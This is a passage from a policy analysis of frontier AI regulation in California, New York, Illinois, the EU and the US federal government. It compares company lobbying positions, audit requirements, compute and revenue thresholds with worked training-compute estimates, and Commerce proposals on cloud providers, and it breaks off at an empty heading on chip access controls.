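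OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions have moved closer since 2024. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. It says that Anthropic first raised concerns about the bill, then helped shape the final version, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a "trust-but-verify" approach. OpenAI took no public position on that bill, but wrote to Newsom asking California to harmonise its rules with federal and international ones.

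Their sharpest disagreement came in Illinois in April 2026, over two other bills. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

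Oddly, the shield would have made developers harder to sue for larger disasters than for smaller ones. If a developer carelessly skipped a test and its model then helped someone kill 20 people, the families could sue for negligence. If the same mistake led to 200 deaths, they would have to prove recklessness. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, and the threat of further damages does little to make a bankrupt company more careful. This is a serious argument for treating catastrophes differently, but it supports requiring precautions in advance, as SB 315 does, rather than removing the deterrent that remains.

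OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is consistent with wanting to avoid large lawsuits. Anthropic's opposition is harder to explain by money alone, because the bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. Anthropic may have acted from conviction, or valued its reputation as the more cautious company more than legal protection that was unlikely to pass.

Anthropic's support for SB 3261, the bill it preferred at the time, is less clear evidence of conviction. The bill required safety plans and incident reports, and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That liability would have cost OpenAI and Google more than Anthropic, because they serve teenagers and Anthropic has restricted its consumer chatbot to adults.

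Both companies then supported SB 315, which contained neither the shield nor the new liability. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has since called the company's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The Daily Herald reports that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of proprietary information. Anthropic thus influenced the details of its own supervision, though any company expecting an audit would have raised these concerns.

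*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's current position. OpenAI supports published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and it wants other states to copy the same elements until Congress acts. Lehane warns that additional provisions would lead to "policy creep". OpenAI thinks the federal government should test the most advanced models itself, because states lack the expertise and access to classified systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework to 2 June 2026, about a month before Pritzker signed SB 315.

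OpenAI now accepts the outside checks it resisted in 2024. One reason is probably that the accompanying requirements are now much lighter. SB 315 imposes no shutdown duty, does not hold developers responsible for other companies' derivatives of their models, and creates no new right to sue over harm. Another reason is that complying with one set of state duties costs less than complying with several. In April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could together set "a de facto national direction of travel".

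Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but it has supported state action more consistently. It has not always asked for heavier duties than legislators wanted. CSIS found that Anthropic's 2025 model legislation was among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and the only one without security measures to protect an AI model from theft.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the investors

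The table gives each developer's position on the four measures. Most entries for 2024 and 2025 rely on the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules and summarises the companies' letters in its own words.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position, but asked for harmonised rules | Expressed support when Hochul signed it | Supported |
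| Anthropic | Concerned, then cautiously supportive | Endorsed | Expressed support when Hochul signed it | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | TechNet, which represents it, opposed | An industry group with ties to it opposed | No reply to reporters |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through associations | No reply to reporters |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported | No public position | No public position | No reply to reporters |

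Google objected to SB 1047 in its own name, arguing that safety rules would burden developers and that state oversight would fragment regulation. Since then, trade associations have made most of the public arguments. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre carried a report that Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to questions about SB 315 when it passed. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose partners include Google, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, urged legislators to vote no. The group's opposition makes it more likely that Google disliked the audit requirement, but partners do not necessarily agree with every letter the group sends.

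The same caution applies to Andreessen Horowitz in 2026. The firm campaigned openly against SB 1047 in 2024. An investor in many start-ups has reason to oppose rules that might one day apply to them, and to value downloadable models that let a start-up avoid paying a frontier developer.

Meta released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to use and modify, so a duty covering derivatives made by other companies would have been a heavier burden for Meta than for OpenAI. Meta lobbied against SB 1047, and it opposed the RAISE Act through groups that included the AI Alliance, an association of open-source developers, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

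There is even less direct evidence of what Microsoft wanted. It belongs to BSA, which objected to SB 1047 and opposed SB 53, but membership doesn't show that Microsoft agreed, since OpenAI is also a member and took no public position on SB 53. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. All five therefore accept some outside testing, at least when it is voluntary and a federal agency does it.

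### Are there any auditors?

Most of the opposition to the Illinois law concerned the audit. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked Governor Pritzker on behalf of the trade association NetChoice to veto the bill or at least remove the audit requirement. She argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". Three days later, CCIA (2026) also requested a veto. It wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which is studying whether suitable metrics, standards and auditors exist before it requires anything. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) agreed in a letter to the bill's Senate sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors.

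Workday had made much the same argument against audits of hiring tools in 2023. One reply is that few people will train as AI auditors until a law creates demand for them. Bos anticipated this reply, saying her complaint was that the bill provided no way to develop standards or certify auditors, not that the market needed time. Her criticism is reasonable, since "generally accepted auditing standards" has a much clearer meaning for a company's accounts than for its tests on biological weapons.

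However, the Illinois audit is easier to carry out than its opponents imply, because the auditor does not have to certify that a model is safe. If a developer promises in its framework to test before every release whether the model can help with pathogens, the auditor can look for the test results, check their dates and ask who approved the release. A competent auditor could do this without a settled science of AI safety. The audit is harder when the developer promises only "appropriate" mitigations, and in those cases TechNet's complaint to legislators about "highly subjective determinations" has some force.

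The audit's main weakness is that it covers the easier question of whether a company followed its framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, told WTTW News that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

Bos also warned of disproportionate harm to start-ups. This is unconvincing because companies below the revenue line do not need an audit, and a start-up that grew past it could afford an auditor.

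### What a software vendor stands to gain or lose

These laws impose almost nothing directly on the vendor in the Denver example, so its interest lies in what happens to its supplier.

The vendor gains some assurance. When a bank or hospital asks whether the model behind its software is secure, the vendor can point to a published framework and, from 2028, an audit report. The vendor also learns the model's intended uses and general restrictions, and may get some warning if a supplier has weak controls.

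But most of this information does not help a company that sells hiring software, because the tests concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the three laws requires the frontier developer to test whether its model gives lower scores to older applicants, or to describe its training data to the vendor. Colorado's 2026 law requires the vendor to describe that data to employers, so a modest duty on the developer to disclose it would help the vendor more than a long report on biological weapons.

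The cost that suppliers pass on is probably small. Suppose the duties cost a frontier developer $10 million a year and it raises its prices to recover all of it. A developer with $500 million in revenue would need to charge 2% more, and one with $10 billion would need to charge 0.1% more. A vendor that spends $2 million a year on model access would pay an extra $40,000 in the first case and $2,000 in the second, neither of which would justify much lobbying.

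An interruption in supply would be far more serious. If the vendor had fine-tuned its hiring tool from a covered model, the tool could have counted as a derivative under SB 1047, and a shutdown could have disabled it for all 400 employers at once. BSA's 2024 letter criticised the duty because developers cannot control what others do with derivatives. It did not mention customers, who had good reason to worry about losing their software.

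Vendors could also lose access to open-weight models, which they can download, modify and run on their own servers. These models give vendors an alternative if a frontier developer raises its prices or changes its terms. The AI Alliance (2025) told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE bill would harm open-source innovation by effectively blocking the release of frontier open-source models in the state and making developers liable for uses they could not control. The final law omitted the broader restrictions on release, so this fear was more reasonable in June 2025 than it is now. BSA had earlier welcomed amendments that excused open-source developers from parts of SB 1047's shutdown duty. In December 2026 it still argued that a healthy AI ecosystem depends on both proprietary and open-weight models, and on organisations being able to choose between them.

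BSA's general position on frontier duties is harder to reconcile with its vendors' interests. In a letter against SB 53, BSA (2025) said that California should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the models. Workday and many other BSA members sell tools for those uses, so self-interest should lead them to prefer a law that regulates their suppliers over one that regulates their own products.

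BSA may have been protecting its members that train models, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. It may also have feared that a law on the largest models would gradually extend to smaller ones. Its letter gives some support to both explanations, since BSA warned that the bill could stifle frontier model development in California and criticised several definitions as too broad. BSA also predicted that published safety protocols could become "a roadmap for bad actors", although SB 53 as enacted allows redactions.

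Some of BSA's objections seem to have been to the duty to report incidents more than to its details. In 2024 it called SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline unreasonable, and in 2025 it said the same of SB 53's 15-day deadline. Its letters on both bills gave the example of an employee who gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. Illinois legislators addressed that example by counting unauthorised access as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

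By the summer of 2026, BSA had become more accommodating. In a statement on its website, BSA (2026) called a bipartisan federal draft on frontier safety "credible and substantive". In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee that July, BSA (2026) accepted that duties might be appropriate for models that pose material national security risks. It wanted the duties to cover only expert-level help with weapons and advanced cyberattacks, with any incident reports going to a single national body. The letter did not ask for outside audits of frontier models. BSA paired its acceptance with a request that Congress displace state rules, so the acceptance is weak evidence that the group would welcome another law like Illinois's.

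Employers, hospitals, banks and schools seem to have left this argument to broad business groups. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber asked for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. Many of the Chamber's members use AI without training any, but it also represents technology companies, so we can't tell from the letter what a typical hospital thought. End deployers had little reason to spend money on the issue, because the duties fell on frontier developers and a hospital would benefit no more than anyone else from preventing a national catastrophe.

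### The same dispute in Europe

European companies had argued in 2023 over whether the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models or only the products built on them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lobbied against strict duties for models such as GPT-4 unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Google wanted regulation to target downstream applications, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. The French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha also resisted binding duties on models, and in November the French and German governments joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead.

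The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted model makers to carry more of the responsibility because its members would build products on models they could not inspect. If the law regulated only the finished product, a small company might have to answer for faults in a model that only a much larger company could test or repair. One would expect this position from downstream vendors, and it is nearly the opposite of what BSA later told California. European model makers and American software vendors made similar arguments, probably for different reasons.

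As a compromise, the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and prepare technical documentation, including information for companies that build the model into their own systems. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the American frontier laws, the Denver vendor lacks the information that the AI Act requires for downstream companies.

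A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, fills in the details. CSIS notes that the code covers risks the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

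The code also requires outside evaluation, over industry's objection that this went beyond the act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". But a company can avoid an outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. The second exception addresses the complaint that auditors do not exist, and Illinois legislators could have used it to answer NetChoice, though a company that would rather not be evaluated may not search hard for experts.

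OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, as did some companies known mainly for business software, including ServiceNow. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went further than the act. As Mistral did, a company may fight a duty and then accept it once the law is settled. The act's rules applied whether or not a company signed, but signing offered a simpler way to demonstrate compliance.

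The 2026 changes to the AI Act came from a November 2025 European Commission proposal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply to companies that sell or use tools for decisions such as hiring and lending. The proposal largely left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it mainly benefited vendors and end deployers.

### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but on 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

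Google, Meta and xAI, which had not publicly supported the Illinois audit, have therefore promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires them. If they keep that promise, their trade associations will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the work. NetChoice's other objection is stronger against the accord than against the Illinois law, because the companies are due to choose their auditors before the minimum standards exist.

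Five of the six companies train models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes the chips for them. Microsoft and Amazon made no commitment under the accord, and neither did any employer, bank, hospital, school or company that only sells software built on other firms' models. A company that breaks its promise may embarrass itself and annoy the administration, but the accord gives the Denver vendor and its customers no legal right to see an audit.

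## Compute and revenue thresholds

The US state laws on frontier AI cover companies that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and reserve the heaviest duties for those with high revenue. The European Union sets thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations, without a revenue test for either.

### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

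C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters in use.

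Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is above the EU's 10^25 threshold and below the American one. It is also close to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

The lower European threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, and so whether its provider must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 operations, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission considers this amount typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The formula gives a similar figure,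 9 × 10^22, for a billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission had first proposed 10^22. The Commission explained that the models below 10^23 in its list of examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the rules should cover.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider takes on heavier safety duties. The American threshold is ten times higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.6 times a year, so the gap between the two thresholds equals about 18 months of growth.

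### When fine-tuning makes a vendor a model provider

If the Denver vendor fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of job applications, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^21 operations. That is 1/15,000 of the compute used in the original training.

Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the vendor would need to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of one billion. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the threshold amounts to a third of the original training tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat large and small models equally, and it admits that few modifications currently meet it.

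The draft was stricter on some modifications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider's own changes to its model would have created a new model at about 3 × 10^21 operations. A fine-tuning run like the vendor's would have been just under that threshold, and another half a billion tokens would have pushed it over. In April 2025, BSA had asked European officials to set a high threshold for integrators. The final threshold is about as high as an integrator could hope for, but many others answered the same consultation, so BSA's request may not be the reason.

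Frontier developers often keep their training compute secret, which is a bigger problem for an integrator that does much heavier training. If the integrator cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or 3.3 × 10^24, for any model with systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, a third of which is 1.5 × 10^26. An integrator without that information could cross the threshold with about one forty-sixth as much compute as one that had it. Large integrators therefore have good reason to ask their suppliers for the figure.

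A vendor can also become a provider without changing the model. If the frontier developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the vendor sells a product containing the model there anyway, the European Commission treats the vendor as the model's provider. A company that does heavily modify a model has to document only its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the full set of risk duties.

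The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind companies or courts. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to have left them unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published in late July, still gives 10^23 as the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still describes the one-third rule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

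The vendor gets a similar result under American law, for a different reason. California's SB 53 counts the computing power a company uses itself, and the vendor used about a forty-thousandth of the 10^26 operations that set the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Without the limit to a company's own computing, this might bring the vendor under the law, because a model above the threshold stays above it after fine-tuning.

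Even the vetoed SB 1047 would not have treated the vendor as the developer of a new covered model. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the version it examined counted a fine-tuned model as newly covered only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 12,500 times as many as the vendor's run. The bill threatened vendors through its shutdown duty for derivative models.

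### Revenue tests and the companies they cover

The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 says that a company that crosses the state's compute threshold without reaching $500 million in revenue must still publish a high-level transparency report and, like every frontier developer, report serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, excludes any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, an exclusion that California, New York and Illinois do not have.

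Suppose three companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company with $30 million in revenue has light duties in California and none under the federal draft. The company with $200 million has light duties under both, and the company with $600 million has the full set of duties under both.

The table compares some of Epoch AI's estimates, which run to mid-2025, with the two higher thresholds. The European duties also depend on whether the developer offers the model in the EU.

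| Model and developer | Estimated training operations | EU line of 10^25 | American line of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3, xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Above | Probably above |
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Above | Probably below |
| Llama 3.1-405B, Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Mistral Large 2, Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
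| Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Metabrain, Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | Just above | Below |

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, shows why legislators combine compute and revenue tests. Its revenue is far above $500 million, but its AI model, Metabrain, is below the compute threshold, so the American laws would not cover it. xAI is well over the compute threshold, and because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, it qualifies as a large developer through its owner, SpaceX, regardless of its own revenue.

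Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI's estimates do not fully support that list, because they include no Meta model above 10^26 and no Microsoft model at or above 10^25. Both companies may have trained larger models since then, or without announcing them.

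Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. When developers do not publish enough detail, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and on models with known compute that method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Regulators therefore depend on companies' own figures. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished, and explain how it made the estimate.

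### Where companies want the line

Vendors have an interest in a compute threshold far above what they use. If the Denver vendor trained its own small model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, it would use 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the lowest European threshold and about 1/1,200 of the American one. A hospital or bank that only uses AI would notice a lower threshold mainly if its suppliers raised prices or withdrew an open-weight model.

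In June 2026 BSA named "model definitions" and "regulatory thresholds" among the parts of the federal draft it wanted to comment on, but did not say why. The draft's current thresholds would not affect a typical vendor, so BSA was probably concerned about how they might change. The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce write rules on when a modification is "substantial" or "material", and would have a federal agency recommend new definitions every year. Members that build on models would want modifications to stay outside the definition of development. Members that train models, such as OpenAI and Cohere, might care more about the revenue tests. The statement fits all these concerns and does not show which mattered most.

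The exact compute threshold matters little to OpenAI and Anthropic, because their largest training runs will exceed any that legislators are likely to choose. Moving it mainly changes how many rivals share their duties. If the two companies wanted to burden smaller competitors, they would have had reason to oppose revenue exemptions, but both supported the Illinois law, which contains one. This counts against the earlier prediction that companies well above the threshold would oppose exemptions for smaller ones. Their support is only modest evidence of conviction, though, because few small companies could afford to train a model above the threshold. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 operations, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 would cost around $100 million.

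Google's objections to SB 1047 do not tell us whether a higher line would have satisfied it.

Start-ups have stronger grounds for complaint in Europe than in America, because the 10^25 presumption has no revenue test. A new company that crosses the threshold faces the same kind of safety duties as Google. In 2025, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Mistral would probably benefit most, since a move to 10^26 would have exempted Mistral Large 2 from the presumption but not Grok-3. Yoshua Bengio, who had insisted on outside evaluations in the European code of practice, also supported revising the threshold. This resembles the coalitions of commercial and moral interests that Yandle described, although Bengio also wanted companies to have a way to rebut the presumption.

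The AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers lose this exemption at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, where a model is treated as having systemic risk. Llama 3.1-405B would be over that threshold, based on its estimated training compute. The European Commission also denies the exemption to models whose licences bar commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Integrators have mixed interests because they want a supply of open models, but the exemption removes their legal right to documentation about those models.

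### Does compute measure risk?

The most serious criticism of these thresholds is that a model's training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and good evidence supports it.

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmark scores because newer models need less compute to reach a given score, so the estimate would have been too high. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models.

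Companies can also use more computation when they run a model. This requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model works through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses 100 times as many and may well solve problems it would otherwise fail. The legal count stays at 3.6 × 10^25 in both cases. Because scores also depend on computation used at run time, Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from theirs. It thinks the smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25. OpenAI is over the threshold because of its other models, but a company that made only models like these might fall below it.

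A fixed threshold also covers more models than legislators had in mind. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will not be close to the most capable models of their time. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models that the critics worry about.

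Defenders reply that compute is only a first filter. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most suitable measure for now. A company plans its computing budget before training starts, so it knows early whether it will have duties, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only after training has produced something to test. The amount of compute is also fairly hard to dispute. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must carry out tests, but poor reasons to use it to decide who pays damages, because a model just above the line may be no more dangerous than one just below it.

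A compute threshold needs a way to correct misclassifications, and the European law has two. The provider of a model above 10^25 can argue that its model is not among the most capable, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and safety measures do not count in its favour. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of either. Under SB 53, developers use capability tests in their safety frameworks to decide on precautions, but only a company already over 10^26 has to write a framework.

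The European test of ability is whether a model matches "the most advanced models", and the Commission says this standard will rise as AI improves. This is a weakness because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen may no longer be among the most advanced in two years, but it will be just as dangerous unless defences have improved.

Powers to update the threshold have so far achieved little. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year, while New York's law gives regulators power to make rules. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and, according to its FAQ, must do so when technology requires it. In February 2026 an internal Commission document listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*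 (2026). But the same document put off work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, which a test based on ability would need, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

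## Cloud providers that rent computing power and resell models

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so a regulator that doubted a developer's figure for training compute could ask the cloud company. American officials tried to arrange something like this in 2024, and cloud companies objected. They also resell other firms' models through platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex. Renting out computing power has been the subject of a series of proposed rules and, since November 2026, a strict export control, but very few rules, proposed or in force, cover reselling models.

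### Identity checks and foreign training runs

The US Department of Commerce (2024) published its first proposal on 29 January, to carry out two executive orders. President Trump signed one on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden signed the other, on AI, in October 2023.

Suppose an American cloud company sells capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it on to a start-up in Jakarta. Under the proposal, the reseller would have had to verify the start-up's identity, much as a bank checks a new customer, and the American company would have had to make sure that it did. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that the American company would have had 30 days to end the relationship if it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed a problem. The company would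 also have had to report to Commerce if it learned that the start-up's order could result in a large AI model with the potential for malicious cyber activity.

An ordinary fine-tuning run like the Denver vendor's would not have led to a report, because Biden's order set a far higher interim threshold of 10^26 operations. But a foreign vendor doing the same work would still have had to prove its identity.

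Commerce received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, 2024). Amazon Web Services (AWS) argued that the rule would harm national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to less secure computers on customers' own premises (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). The trade association CCIA (2024) called the requirements costly and warned that they would harm customers' privacy and American companies' competitiveness. It also said that reports on AI models would damage public trust in American providers, and that Commerce risked exceeding the authority Congress had given it. BSA (2024) was milder, accepting targeted checks on customers for the most capable models and asking Commerce to handle the two orders separately.

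AWS's argument about foreign competition is strong for the identity checks. The checks would have applied only to American companies and their resellers, so a German shop that didn't want to hand over documents to rent a small server could have used a German provider. The argument is weaker for the largest training runs, because few foreign providers could have supplied enough advanced chips. Confidentiality matters more for those runs, because a foreign start-up's training plans are a trade secret, and its American cloud provider would have passed them to a government that wants American AI companies to win.

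Cloud companies also have only a partial view of what their customers run. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the computation. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. The limit is

10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds = 7.8 × 10^25 operations

The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 without looking at the customer's data. If the customer rents 20,000 chips, the limit rises to 1.6 × 10^26. The provider then can't tell from the bill whether the customer is training one large model, training several small ones or answering users' questions. A customer could also start a run with one provider and finish it with another. These blind spots are a good reason not to make providers judge what a model can do, but providers could still report very large rentals.

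Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) questioned whether training was the right thing to monitor. They pointed to a report that criminals were using Llama 2, a model Meta had already trained and released. A hacker who downloads such a model doesn't need to train one, so the researchers suggested that Commerce might do better to look for models in use on cloud platforms, if this was technically feasible.

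Amazon's objections are clear, but the associations' comments do not show what Microsoft, Google or Oracle wanted. There is also little evidence of what frontier developers without a cloud business thought.

### Reports on training runs and clusters

Commerce's second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, came from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The proposal would require American companies to report on their own activities instead of their customers'. A company would have to notify BIS if it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. If a frontier developer rented such a cluster for a large training run, the cloud company would report the cluster and the developer would report the run.

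A cluster of that size would need 100,000 of the chips in the example above. At full speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Chips run well below full speed in real training runs, so a month is more realistic.

Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work.

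CCIA (2024) answered that this estimate, an average of 333 hours per company, was far too low. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The workload objection is unconvincing, because even ten times as many hours would occupy about two full-time employees at a company that can afford to buy or rent 100,000 advanced chips. CCIA's security argument was stronger, because the proposal relied on email. CCIA asked for a safer way to submit information and an explicit exemption from public records requests.

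CCIA did not challenge Commerce's authority this time, and said it appreciated the effort to make powerful models safe. Its response probably changed because the January proposal would have made cloud companies investigate many customers, while in September Commerce proposed asking a few large companies to describe their own facilities.

California's SB 1047 combined elements of both proposals. It used the same threshold to define a cluster, 10^20 operations a second. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models. These duties would have covered American customers as well as foreign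 ones. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 contains no similar duties.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the main basis for requiring reports on training runs and clusters. Commerce could still have pursued the identity checks under Trump's own 2021 order, which did not depend on Biden's. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

### Controls on remote access to chips

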